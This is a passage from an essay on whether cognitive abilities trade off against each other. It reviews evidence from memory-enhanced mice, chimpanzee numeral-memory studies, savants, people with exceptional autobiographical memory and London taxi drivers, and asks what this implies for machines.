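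The essayist Gwern Branwen applied the law to drugs meant to improve thinking and was sceptical of most of them, except stimulants and modafinil. His *'Algernon's Law' directory* collects research on possible trade-offs, including the energy a growing brain uses, the functions of sleep, and young chimpanzees' memory for numerals. This approach is useful because it looks for the specific drawback of an enhancement rather than treating all enhancements with suspicion. If a better brain needs more food, for instance, people in rich countries can easily get it.

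### Three ways to do better than evolution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg developed this idea into a test for proposed improvements to people. For each improvement, they ask why people haven't already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

First, the conditions in which human brains evolved have changed. Food used to be scarce and large-headed babies were dangerous to deliver, but supermarkets and caesarean sections have eased both constraints. Watching for predators also used to matter more than concentrating on a page of text. An intervention that improved concentration and reduced awareness of the surroundings might have killed a hunter-gatherer but could suit an office worker.

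A second possible answer is that people want different things from what evolution selects for. Contraceptives are the clearest case, since evolution never produced a convenient way to avoid having children because it selects for reproduction.

The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't make the change, or hasn't had time. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, use the appendix as an example of the first problem. Having no appendix might be best, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't get rid of it gradually. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

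All three answers apply to computers. They run on electricity instead of scarce food, and their developers choose what to train them for. Bostrom and colleagues give high-performance silicon chips as an example of something evolution probably couldn't have produced. So the fact that evolution never made a brain with a particular combination of abilities is poor evidence that a machine can't have it.

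But an improvement can pass the test and still involve a trade-off, because the test is whether the gain outweighs the loss. The office worker who concentrates better has lost some awareness of the surroundings. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that a greater capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for finding one's way. If improving one of these abilities leaves less room for the others in any system of a given size, a machine of fixed size would have the same trade-off.

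### Mice with better memories

Genetic engineers have made the kind of simple change that Algernon's law is about. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Tang and colleagues (1999) gave mice extra NR2B in the forebrain. NR2B is a component of the NMDA receptor, a protein at the connections between neurons. The receptor responds when a chemical signal arrives from one neuron while the receiving neuron is already active, which helps the brain link two events. NR2B keeps the receptor active for longer, but the brain makes less of it as an animal grows up.

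The mice learned better in several tests. In the water maze, a mouse has to remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water. Most mice need at least six sessions to learn this, but one of the engineered mice needed three, according to journalist Jonah Lehrer's *Small, furry … and smart* (2009). The mice also formed stronger memories of places and sounds associated with electric shocks, and were quicker to learn that the shocks had stopped. Lee's *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (2014) reports that older mice kept the advantage, that their working memory was better too, and that the same change improved memory in rats. Lee lists 47 kinds of genetically altered mice with better memory, although most alterations to genes active in the brain make memory worse.

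Algernon's law predicts a hidden drawback, and Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) reported a possible one in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*. The same kind of mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than ordinary mice to injections that cause inflammation. Bostrom and colleagues think this stronger reaction would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild.

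The result fits the law, but it isn't a trade-off between cognitive abilities. The added gene was active in forebrain areas that process pain as well as those used for memory, and Lee suggests that changing genes only in particular regions or cells might reduce such side effects. The law is also hard to refute, because if nobody finds a cost, a defender can always say that it would show up in the wild.

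Some other strains do seem to have given up one mental ability for another. Lee describes several that remember well but have trouble updating what they have learned. The table compares five of the altered strains, named after the gene or protein involved.

| Change | Better at | Worse at, or other side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More NR2B | Water maze, fear memory, unlearning fear, working memory | More sensitive to lasting pain |
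| More AC1 | Recognising objects | Unlearning fear |
| No FKBP12 in the brain | Fear memory | Learning a new platform position; more repetitive behaviour |
| No GCN2 | Water maze, after light training | Remembering where shocks happened |
| No Cdk5 in the adult forebrain | Fear memory, unlearning fear, learning a new platform position | None mentioned |

The NR2B mice and the Cdk5 mice got better at both remembering a fear and unlearning it, so ordinary mice must be inside the frontier for those two abilities, at least under laboratory conditions. The AC1 and FKBP12 mice had stronger but less flexible memories. Whatever made the AC1 mice inflexible, though, isn't an unavoidable result of remembering more.

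Other evidence is more favourable to the trade-off view. The neuroscientist Alcino Silva told Lehrer that some strains are excellent at complex mazes but struggle with simpler ones, "as if they remember too much". They may be taking in irrelevant details, such as the position of a window, and missing the main clues. The Cdk5 mice may also have lost something that nobody tested. Lee recommends that researchers give every such strain the same broad set of tests, covering movement, anxiety and social behaviour among other things, because most of the drawbacks may still be unknown.

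### Limits that apply to any hardware

A reader with a background in statistics raised a different objection in the comments on Kaura's essay. Some problems require a minimum amount of computation that no improvement in algorithms or hardware can remove. The reader's first example was sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, which is more than 2²¹ but less than 2²², so any program that sorts this way needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. For *n* items, the minimum grows roughly as *n* log *n*.

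The reader's second example was learning from noisy data. If a pollster asks 100 randomly chosen voters about a close election between two candidates, the typical error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes 10,000 voters, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters polled. A superintelligent pollster would have the same problem, unless it knew something else about the voters.

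People who expect machines to improve themselves without end should take these limits seriously. But the limits only set the minimum steps or data each task needs, and don't make one ability interfere with another. People are also generally far from reaching them. A computer can sort a million names almost instantly, though the same limit applies to it as to a clerk sorting cards by hand.

The limits create trade-offs once a budget is fully used, such as when a program has time for only 22 comparisons and needs all of them to sort a list. Every machine has a finite budget, so Kaura's argument can't rule out trade-offs within a particular system. It only suggests that those trade-offs needn't hold back a larger one.

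Another reader of the essay agreed that machines could surpass people but doubted that intelligence is one simple, general procedure. It might have to be a complicated combination of partly specialised systems. Developers would then have to improve it piece by piece, the weakest pieces would hold back the rest, and no single design would be best for every use. An AI could then be free of every biological constraint and still have very uneven abilities.

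### The questions that divide the two views

Both sides accept that resources are finite and that evolution made compromises. They disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **Are the costs seen in animals and people real?** The trade-off view relies on cases such as chimpanzees with fast visual memory and savants, which practice or brain damage might explain instead.
2. **Do any of the costs follow from computation itself?** Only those that do should be expected in every machine.
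3. **Do neural networks have the same trade-offs, and do these shrink as the networks grow?** A loss that stays the same at every size would support Hoel and Kelly.
4. **Do gains in AI spread across abilities?** Training a network in mathematics might improve its programming, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Even without any direct conflict between abilities, progress could be narrow if each one needed separate work.

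## Whether humans gave up visual memory for language

The best-known animal case for a trade-off comes from young chimpanzees that can remember where several numerals were on a screen after seeing them for a fifth of a second. Tetsuro Matsuzawa, the primatologist who led this research at Kyoto University, thinks human ancestors could do the same but lost the ability when they gained language. This is known as the cognitive trade-off hypothesis.

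### Matsuzawa's hypothesis

Matsuzawa reasons that the brain's volume was limited at some point in human evolution, so gaining a new function meant losing an old one. *Primate Memory* (Matsuzawa, 2021) gives the example of a creature in a forest with a brown back, black legs and a white spot on its forehead. A chimpanzee is very good at taking in and remembering all these details at once. A person isn't, but can call the creature an antelope and tell others about it. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa explained that fast visual memory would be useful in the wild, where a chimpanzee arriving at a fig tree needs to know which fruits are ripe and where the high-ranking males are sitting.

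Part of his evidence is that chimpanzees do worse than people at more abstract tasks. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), also by Matsuzawa, lists four such tasks: imitation, matching across the senses, pairing items one to one, and using a symbol in both directions (choosing the symbol for an object, then the object for the symbol). Ai, the chimpanzee he has studied longest, needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and two other chimpanzees needed 83 and 104.

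Matsuzawa also suggests that children lose eidetic imagery as they acquire language. Eidetic imagery is the ability to keep an accurate, detailed image of a picture in mind after someone takes it away. Roberts and Quillinan (2014), in *The Chimp Challenge*, cite an estimate that 2 to 15 per cent of children aged 6 to 10 have this ability, which declines by adulthood.

The hypothesis that humans gave up visual memory for language combines three claims: that chimpanzees are better than people at this kind of memory, that human ancestors had the skill and lost it, and that language caused the loss. Uneven performance across tasks isn't enough to establish it, because a species can be good at one task and bad at others without having traded one ability for another.

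### Ayumu and the students

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) studied three chimpanzee mothers, including Ai, and their young. When the young were four, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. About a year later they added a memory test, the masking task. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the rest, and it had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The young generally did better than their mothers, and Ai's son Ayumu did best.

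In the masking task, players can look for as long as they like before the first touch, so Inoue and Matsuzawa fixed the viewing time to compare the species more strictly. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. The shortest display leaves a person too little time to look around the screen. Guessing would give the right order about once in 120 trials. Ai and Ayumu each had 500 trials, in ten sessions of 50, while nine university students each had a single session of 50.

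Ayumu got about 80 per cent of trials right however short the display was. Ai and the students did worse as the display got shorter, scoring between 20 and 40 per cent at 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa report significant differences between Ayumu and the students only at the two shorter durations. They compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery. His memory of the display also seemed to last. A noise outside once distracted him for about ten seconds, and he still touched the squares in the right order. Ayumu later beat Ben Pridmore, a memory champion, by 90 per cent to 33 on five numerals shown for a fifth of a second, according to Neuroanthropology's *Chimps with Photographic Memories* (2008).

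These results come mostly from one chimpanzee, Ayumu. Ai scored below the students' average, though Matsuzawa says all three young chimpanzees beat people on brief displays. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that Ayumu might have synaesthesia, a condition in which someone may, for example, always see the numeral 5 as blue. Science News Explores' *Chimp's gift for numbers* reports that Matsuzawa still thinks chimpanzees simply recall things faster than people.

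### How much practice each side had

Ayumu had also practised far more than the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the same task, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students for 6,000 trials with displays of 650 milliseconds. When the display was shortened to 210 milliseconds, the students scored 94 and 96 per cent, well above Ayumu.

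| Players | Practice before the test | Score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ayumu | Hundreds of sessions with numerals | About 79% |
| Nine students in the original study | None | 20–40% |
| Two people in Silberberg and Kearns | Practice at the same task | About the same as Ayumu |
| Two students in Cook and Wilson | 6,000 trials at 650 milliseconds | 94% and 96% |

Matsuzawa was unimpressed, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes him describing the memory test as "something a chimpanzee can do immediately". Ayumu's results support this, since his accuracy was steady from the first session with brief displays. But Cook and Wilson's students hadn't practised with brief displays either, and Ayumu was not a beginner. The Kyoto chimpanzees that started with no knowledge of numerals needed between 551 and 944 sessions to learn the order from 1 to 9, or roughly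 28,000 to 47,000 trials at about 50 a session, before they started the masking task. Most of this practice went into learning an order that students already know, so it can't be compared directly with 6,000 trials of memory training, but it probably made the chimpanzees quick at finding numerals on a screen.

Chimpanzees may still be ahead when there are more numerals. Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the test online, and about 170 people played some 16,500 trials in a month. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, 66 players came within 5 per cent of Ayumu's score. This comparison favours people, because Roberts and Quillinan selected these players for their high scores, and the numerals always ran from 1 without gaps, which made them easier to work out. Even so, players got all nine numerals right in only 3 per cent of attempts at 210 milliseconds (75 of 2,347), and the best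 player at that level managed 18 per cent. Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees scoring 80 per cent with eight numerals.

But the online players had little practice. Half of them played 24 trials or fewer, and the most anyone played was 3,382, just over half as many as Cook and Wilson's students. Each additional 1,000 trials was associated with about 11 percentage points more numerals correct, although keen players may have been better from the start. Matsuzawa says his group also gave people a great deal of practice at the masking task, and that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals. People can usually do the nine-numeral task if they first study the screen for ten to twenty seconds. Matsuzawa doesn't say how many trials his participants practised, so it is hard to tell whether they had reached their limit.

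A newer study from Kyoto, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023), doesn't resolve this because the six people in it did only the version without masking, which requires no memory. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa taught the same six chimpanzees two-digit numerals and gave them masked trials too. The young again beat their mothers, and Ayumu had the best average. On one unmasked test with four numerals, the chimpanzees made their first touch after about 700 milliseconds on average, and most of the people after about 1,000. People were generally more accurate when there were two-digit numerals. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa propose a different trade-off, between quick attention to single digits and slower attention to both the digits and the whole number. They acknowledge that years of daily practice may have made the chimpanzees faster.

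Current evidence suggests that chimpanzees learn to take in many numerals at a glance more easily than people do, and they may be able to take in more at once. With five numerals, they do no better than well-practised people.

### Other kinds of memory

Besides remembering a brief display, working memory involves keeping track of changes. The psychologist Christoph Völter and colleagues tested this in *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction* (2019). Thirteen zoo chimpanzees searched a set of boxes for food, waiting 15 seconds between choices, and had to remember which boxes they had already tried. Some remembered at least their last four choices. According to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. The chimpanzees did worse when the researchers gave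 them competing information to remember. In SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Völter compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children.

Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) reach a much lower estimate in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, after reviewing the experiments. They conclude that chimpanzees can hold 2 ± 1 items in working memory, the same level as a child of four or five, compared with 7 ± 2 for human adults. Read had first inferred the figure of two from differences in how well chimpanzees crack nuts. Nut-cracking requires an animal to handle several objects in relation to one another, whereas in Völter's test it only has to recognise places it has been. The human figure is also uncertain. Read and colleagues note that seven relies on memory strategies, and that by another well-known estimate people can attend to only about four items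 at once.

People were far better than chimpanzees at Concentration, a card game in which players turn over cards two at a time to find matching pictures. Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues (2007), in *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, tested 28 students and three chimpanzees on a computer version. With four pairs of cards, the students made about 1.5 errors per game and the chimpanzees made 10.2, while choosing at random would give 12. So chimpanzees don't have better visual memory in general, and any advantage they have is in remembering many items from one brief look.

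### Whether humans lost the skill

Even a clear advantage for chimpanzees wouldn't show that people had lost anything. The two species' last common ancestor, which lived five to seven million years ago, may have had this kind of memory, as Matsuzawa supposes, or chimpanzees may have evolved it later because it was useful in forests. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same tests to gorillas and orangutans, whose ancestors branched off earlier. If they did as well as Ayumu, the common ancestor probably had the skill too, and if they didn't, chimpanzees more likely gained it later.

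The practice studies also suggest that humans haven't completely lost the ability. If the necessary brain machinery were gone, two students shouldn't have been able to outperform Ayumu after 6,000 trials. People may still lack something needed for eight or nine numerals, or they may just need more practice. Roberts and Quillinan found that, with nine numerals, players got the first one right about 80 per cent of the time but soon lost track of the others. They concluded that people can identify the numerals in a brief display but can't remember their positions for long.

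### Whether language caused the loss

Language might interfere with visual memory while a person is doing the task, or it might, during evolution, have taken over part of the brain that visual memory used. The first possibility is easier to test.

In the card game Concentration, words and symbols seem to help players connect what was on a card with where it was. Washburn and colleagues asked 40 students to play with six pairs of cards and, in half the games, to keep repeating the word "the", which makes it hard to name the pictures silently. The repetition raised their errors from 9.0 to 17.6 per game, whereas errors should have fallen if language got in the way. The study also tested chimpanzees that had learned a symbol language. With four pairs, they made 6.5 errors when the cards showed symbols they knew, compared with 10.2 with ordinary pictures.

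Tests closer to Ayumu's have less clear results. In *Visuospatial Working Memory of Serial Order in Humans and Chimpanzees*, Charanek (2020) had people do masking tasks while remembering an eight-digit sequence, which occupied their verbal memory. The effect of language depended on how the items appeared. Roberts and Quillinan replaced numerals with colours, arrows and invented symbols, which carry less meaning and should have been easier if meaning hindered players. Players got about 10 per cent fewer right, but they were also less familiar with the symbols.

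These experiments can't rule out the evolutionary version, because someone who is repeating "the" still has a brain that evolved for language. Matsuzawa offers evidence from development for that version, but chimpanzees show the same pattern without learning to speak. Two of the Kyoto mothers, Chloe and Pan, learned the order of the numerals about as quickly as the young did, yet neither got beyond four numerals in the masking task, while their daughters reached seven and six. Age therefore seems to weaken this memory even in animals without language. Age also complicates the comparison between Ai, who had years of training in symbols, and Ayumu, who hadn't, because Ai was more than twenty years older.

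The other main objection is that the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its cortex has about twice as many cells, so humans could have gained language without giving up any memory. Matsuzawa can answer that the loss happened early, before the brain had grown so large. But then the larger brain could have regained the skill later, unless the skill was no longer useful. If it disappeared because nobody needed it, its loss isn't evidence of a trade-off, since language might never have needed the resources it used.

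Two abilities can compete for one brain region even when other regions have spare capacity, so total brain size can't tell us whether humans gave up visual memory for language. To support Matsuzawa's explanation, researchers would need to find a region that handles this kind of memory in chimpanzees and language in people.

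## Whether savants and people with exceptional memory pay for their gifts

If memory for detail competes with language or abstract thought, people with exceptional memories should have more trouble than others understanding what they remember. Some famous cases fit this prediction, and people who think evolution has already balanced human abilities often cite them. But psychologists have studied larger groups, including London taxi drivers, whom they tested before and after years of memorising streets.

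### Savants and their disabilities

Savants have a skill that is outstanding compared with their other abilities, but not necessarily with other people's. It is usually in art, music, mathematics, mechanical or spatial work, or calendar calculation (naming the weekday of a given date). Most savants are autistic, and *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that up to 37 per cent of autistic people have such a skill. Few savants have skills that would be remarkable in anyone, such as Stephen Wiltshire's ability to draw whole cities in detail from memory.

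Every savant has a disability by definition, whether or not it is related to the skill. Comparing savants with people who have the same disability but no special skill is more informative. An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues cite made this comparison for autism and found no difference in standard intelligence between the two groups. If savant skills used up resources that other abilities needed, we might expect the savants to have scored lower.

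### Snyder's theory of hidden detail

Allan Snyder (2009) argues in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* that everyone's brain holds the information that savant skills depend on. The brain turns detailed information from the senses into concepts, and then keeps most of the detail out of awareness. Most people looking at a horse are aware of a horse, but not of the exact lines and shadows they would need to draw it. Snyder thinks this suppression fails in savants, so they are aware of the details. He suggests that the suppression is useful to everyone else because concepts allow quick decisions from partial information.

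If he is right, there is a trade-off between access to details and use of concepts, but a shortage of storage doesn't cause it, because every brain already stores the details.

Snyder's best evidence from patients is that some people develop savant-like skills after brain damage. Frontotemporal dementia destroys cells at the front and sides of the brain, and a few patients have become skilled at art or music while losing their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Similar skills have appeared after strokes and injuries on the left side of the brain, and some faded as the patient recovered. These cases are more persuasive than those of people born with both a skill and a disability, because the skill appeared after the damage. However, most people with dementia or a stroke gain no such skill, and those who do may have improved partly because they could no longer work and had more time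 to practice.

Snyder and his colleagues tried to produce the same effect safely with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation. A coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that temporarily reduce activity in the area beneath it. The researchers aimed the pulses at the left anterior temporal lobe, a region behind the left temple that is important for understanding the meanings of words and objects. In the drawing, proofreading and number experiments, the stimulation lasted 15 minutes.

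| Task | Healthy volunteers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing a dog, horse or face from memory | 11 | Four changed their way of drawing markedly |
| Spotting a repeated word in a familiar proverb | The same 11 | Two improved |
| Guessing how many items, from 50 to 150, were on a screen for 1.5 seconds | 12 | Ten improved, and eight of them got worse again within an hour |
| Avoiding false memories of studied material | 14 | 36 per cent fewer false memories, with true memories intact |

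The number experiment is the most convincing. All 12 volunteers also had a sham session with no active stimulation, and none of the eight showed the same rise and fall in it. By chance, a person would do best straight after the real stimulation one time in three, and not do best straight after the sham two times in three. Both would happen two times in nine, so the probability of eight people out of 12 showing this pattern by chance is roughly one in a thousand.

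The drawing experiment is weaker. Only two of the four people whose drawings changed had a sham session, and a change in how someone draws isn't necessarily an improvement. Another study reported improved drawing, but Snyder called the evidence preliminary and said independent researchers needed to replicate it.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether the gains come with losses. Other researchers have found that people understand words, pictures and idioms less well after stimulation of the left temporal lobe, as Snyder's theory predicts. But the gains and losses come from different experiments on different people. To demonstrate a trade-off, researchers would need to show that the same pulses make the same person better at guessing numbers and worse at understanding words.

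### Practice and cognitive style

Hughes and colleagues tested other explanations by giving questionnaires to 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them, and 31 adults with neither autism nor savant skills. The questions covered sensitivity to sights and sounds, obsessive behaviour, thinking style, autistic traits, and "systemising", the drive to find rules and patterns.

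One trade-off theory they tested holds that autistic people who take little interest in social life have time and mental resources left over to develop a talent. If so, savants should have weaker social skills than other autistic people, but the two groups reported about the same social and communication skills. Savants did report more sensitivity, more systemising, more technical and spatial interests, and a stronger need to get things "just right". This suggests that savants practise obsessively, not that they have less of some other ability.

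The results give Snyder little support either. Both autistic groups reported focusing on details more than the third group did, but the savants didn't report it more than the other autistic people. These are self-reports, though, and on one measure the data were too weak to rule out a difference. Hughes and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which savants had an advantage with details on a more engaging task.

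In a second experiment, 13 savants, 10 other autistic people and 35 controls learned calendar calculation, which none of the savants could already do. An online course of about 35 minutes taught them rules for 2015, such as that March and November start on the same weekday. The savants then got about 74 per cent of answers right, the controls 77 per cent and the other autistic people 58 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the harder questions, the savants took 17.8 seconds on average and each of the other groups took about 12.

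The savants therefore showed no immediate gift for calendar rules. Hughes and colleagues think they were slower because they checked their answers more carefully, which fits the questionnaire results. The savants may also have found the task harder, although all three groups had been equally fast and accurate at mental arithmetic beforehand. Either way, the experiment supports explanations based on practice and cognitive style, and gives no sign that a savant skill weakens other abilities. Its main weakness is that the participants reported their own skills, which nobody tested. They were also all able to complete an online study alone, so the results may not apply to savants with severe disabilities.

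### Shereshevsky

Solomon Shereshevsky is the best-known example of someone whose memory seemed to get in the way of thinking. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied him for about thirty years. *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* (Fornazzari, Leggieri and colleagues, 2018) reports that Shereshevsky could repeat long lists of words and a lengthy mathematical formula just as accurately 12 and 16 years after learning them. He also reported memories from the age of one.

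Shereshevsky's synaesthesia involved several senses, so a noise could also produce a colour, a taste or a feeling of touch. He couldn't understand poetry, metaphors or abstract ideas, and said he had to see something to understand it. Faces confused him because he saw them as "changing patterns of light and shade". If he read while eating, the taste of the food made it hard to follow the text.

That last detail suggests that vivid sensations might create a trade-off by leaving less attention for meaning. But Fornazzari and colleagues note that people with synaesthesia are usually good with metaphors, so synaesthesia alone probably doesn't explain his difficulties. They suggest that he had undiagnosed autism, which might account for both the memory and the trouble with abstraction. This is speculative, since he had long been dead and they were working from Luria's book. He also owed part of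 his success to imagining each item at a different point along a street, a technique that other people can learn.

Fornazzari and colleagues discuss Shereshevsky alongside Ireneo Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers everything after a head injury and can't generalise. The real evidence for the trade-off comes from Shereshevsky alone, and nobody knows how well he would have understood poetry with an ordinary memory. Borges's story makes the trade-off easy to believe but adds no evidence for it.

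### People who remember almost every day

People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) provide a better test because there are more of them. Given a date from decades ago, they can usually say what day of the week it was and what they did. Researchers have identified nearly a hundred such people since describing the first modern case in 2006.

LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked 27 people with HSAM and 20 controls to describe each day of the past week, and the same dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later, they asked about that week again. Both groups initially gave a similar number of details about the week. After a month, the people with HSAM gave about 18 more details per date than the controls, and for dates ten years ago they gave about 14 more. People with HSAM seem to take in a normal amount and then forget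 much less of it, although finer measures might reveal a difference within the first week.

Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed 20 studies and found that people with HSAM mostly performed like other people on tests of other abilities. This suggests that keeping so many details doesn't interfere with other kinds of thinking. Their intelligence, language, mental imagery and creative thinking were generally normal, and their memory was ordinary for many things that didn't involve them. In one study, a researcher asked people about their lives and told them anecdotes in return. People with HSAM later remembered their own answers unusually well, but remembered the anecdotes no better than anyone else.

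People with HSAM also form false memories about as often as controls in a common test. Participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Someone who stored each word literally and missed what the words had in common shouldn't make this mistake, so people with HSAM still pick up a common theme despite their unusual memory for days.

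The review reports some weaknesses, but few of them recur from person to person. One woman was slow at physical tasks, while another had normal speed but trouble understanding other people's emotions. As a group, people with HSAM scored lower on flexible thinking, particularly on tolerance for ambiguity. Many also have obsessive tendencies. In one study, their average score for these tendencies was indistinguishable from that of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which might mean that they keep memories fresh by going over them repeatedly. But several people with HSAM have no such symptoms, so obsessiveness doesn't necessarily come with the ability.

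Another possible drawback is difficulty in shutting out unwanted memories. *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared DT, a 33-year-old journalist with HSAM, with 20 men of similar age and education on six tests of mental control. In one test, participants saw colour words printed in ink of a different colour and had to name the ink colour. DT took 25.4 seconds and the others averaged 25.0. The researchers had expected him to be unusually good at shutting things out, since he isn't flooded by memories, but he did neither better nor worse than the others. With only one participant with HSAM, the study could have detected only a large difference, and some of the tests were so easy that nearly everyone got close to full marks.

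### London taxi drivers

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from people who began with ordinary memories. To get a licence, London taxi drivers have to learn the layout of about 25,000 streets and thousands of places, which usually takes three or four years. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009) compared 20 licensed drivers with 20 other men of similar age and estimated IQ. All the differences in this table were statistically significant.

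| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging which of two London landmarks is closer to a third (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Recognising London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| Redrawing a complex figure from memory after a delay (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Rounds of study needed to learn the positions of 16 objects | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Objects placed correctly 30 minutes later (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 |
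| Remembering pairs of words straight away (scaled score) | 10.9 | 12.8 |

The gap on the complex figure is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average driver remembered less of it than about five in six of the other men. But the drivers did about as well as the others on working memory, perception, reasoning, and memory for faces, stories and single words. They were also about as good at redrawing a second complex figure, the Taylor figure.

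Woollett and Maguire used 22 measures of memory, so about one would be expected to differ by chance at the usual threshold. Eight differed, and the taxi drivers did better on three and worse on five. London taxi drivers had also done worse on the complex figure in an earlier study than London bus drivers, who drive in the same traffic but follow fixed routes. So driving in London is unlikely to be the cause of their lower scores on that test.

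Comparing working drivers with other people can't show whether the training caused the difference or people with this pattern of memory are more likely to become taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, therefore tested 79 trainees and 31 controls at the start of training and again three to four years later. Of the trainees who came back, 39 had qualified and 20 had not. At the start, all three groups had similar memory scores and brain scans. By the end, the qualified drivers were better than the controls at judging distances between landmarks and worse at remembering a complex figure. Maguire says in The Naked Scientists' *Navigating a Taxi Driver's Brain* that they had also become worse at other tests of spatial memory since the start of training.

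This is good evidence that learning the streets caused the loss, but some questions remain. The loss in 2011 showed up on the Taylor figure, but working drivers had done about as well as other men on that figure in 2009. The trainees who failed were not significantly worse than the controls at remembering it, which would fit the idea that only successful learning causes a loss, but that doesn't prove they did better than the trainees who qualified. The trainees also decided for themselves how hard to study, and those who qualified had put in about 35 hours a week, twice as many as those who failed.

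It is also unclear what the street knowledge competes with. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming memories, has more grey matter at the back and less at the front in working taxi drivers than in other people. Two findings count against the obvious explanation, that the back grows to hold the map of London and the front shrinks, which weakens other kinds of memory. Among the qualified trainees, the back had grown without measurable shrinkage at the front, even though their memory for the figure was already worse. An earlier study, cited in *London taxi drivers* (Griesbauer, Manley and colleagues, 2021), also found no significant correlation between grey matter at the front and drivers' scores on visual memory tests.

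Another possibility is interference, in which one memory disrupts another that uses the same neurons. Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, showed 20 drivers and 18 controls a film of two walks through an unfamiliar Irish town. The drivers learned the town better, drawing about 9 of its 16 stretches of road on their sketch maps, while the controls drew about 5. So learning London hadn't made the drivers worse at learning new places in general, and had probably helped.

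But the drivers had trouble when the new streets were in London. The researchers mixed photographs of real London streets with photographs of Bath, and told the drivers that part of the area had been rebuilt. The drivers drew only about 34 per cent of the new stretches of road, compared with 57 per cent for the Irish town. Several said they couldn't link the new parts to the old, and some recalled having the same problem when the Canary Wharf district opened. The controls didn't know London well enough to take this test, so we can't tell whether the drivers would have done worse than other people. The results suggest that existing knowledge helps people learn new material that is separate from it, but gets in the way when the new material has to fit inside it.

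Woollett and Maguire report that retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern from working drivers in both memory and brain structure, which suggests that the changes reverse once drivers stop using their knowledge. A reversal would rule out permanent damage but would be consistent with competition for a limited resource.

### How striking cases mislead

People with both a gift and a deficit attract more attention from researchers than people with only a gift. Suppose 100 people have an extraordinary memory and 10 of them have trouble with abstract ideas, the same proportion as in the rest of the population. If researchers write about five of these 10 and five of the other 90, half of the people they describe will have both the gift and the deficit. The two will seem closely connected even though neither affects the other.

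The first person with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) in the modern literature, known as AJ, wrote to researchers because she found her constant remembering "totally exhausting". She also did poorly on a test of switching between rules. Later cases did normally on other tests of mental control, and most people with HSAM turned out to be ordinary in most other ways, so AJ's case alone would have given the misleading impression that remembering everything makes thinking less flexible. The choice of whom to test can also hide a cost. The researchers who tested DT deliberately chose someone with no psychiatric diagnosis, so his results are weak evidence about people with HSAM who have obsessive symptoms.

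Most savants have both a disability and a skill, but there is no good evidence of a trade-off between them. The dementia patients who took up art may be an exception, because their gain may have depended on their loss, but the loss came from disease and was far greater than the gain. Shereshevsky's case could be a trade-off, an undiagnosed condition or a coincidence. The taxi drivers are the most likely example of a real trade-off, and the only people here whom researchers measured before they had the skill. They got much better at finding their way around London and somewhat worse at remembering a drawing.

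## Which trade-offs in the brain follow from computation itself

Interference between memories or tasks can occur in artificial networks too, though the taxi drivers' losses may come from something peculiar to the human brain. Theorists have used such interference to explain why the brain has two memory systems, why people are bad at doing several tasks at once, and why they can keep only a few items in mind. If the theorists are right, machines should have the same problems unless they have ways around them that brains lack.

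### Why new learning can erase old learning

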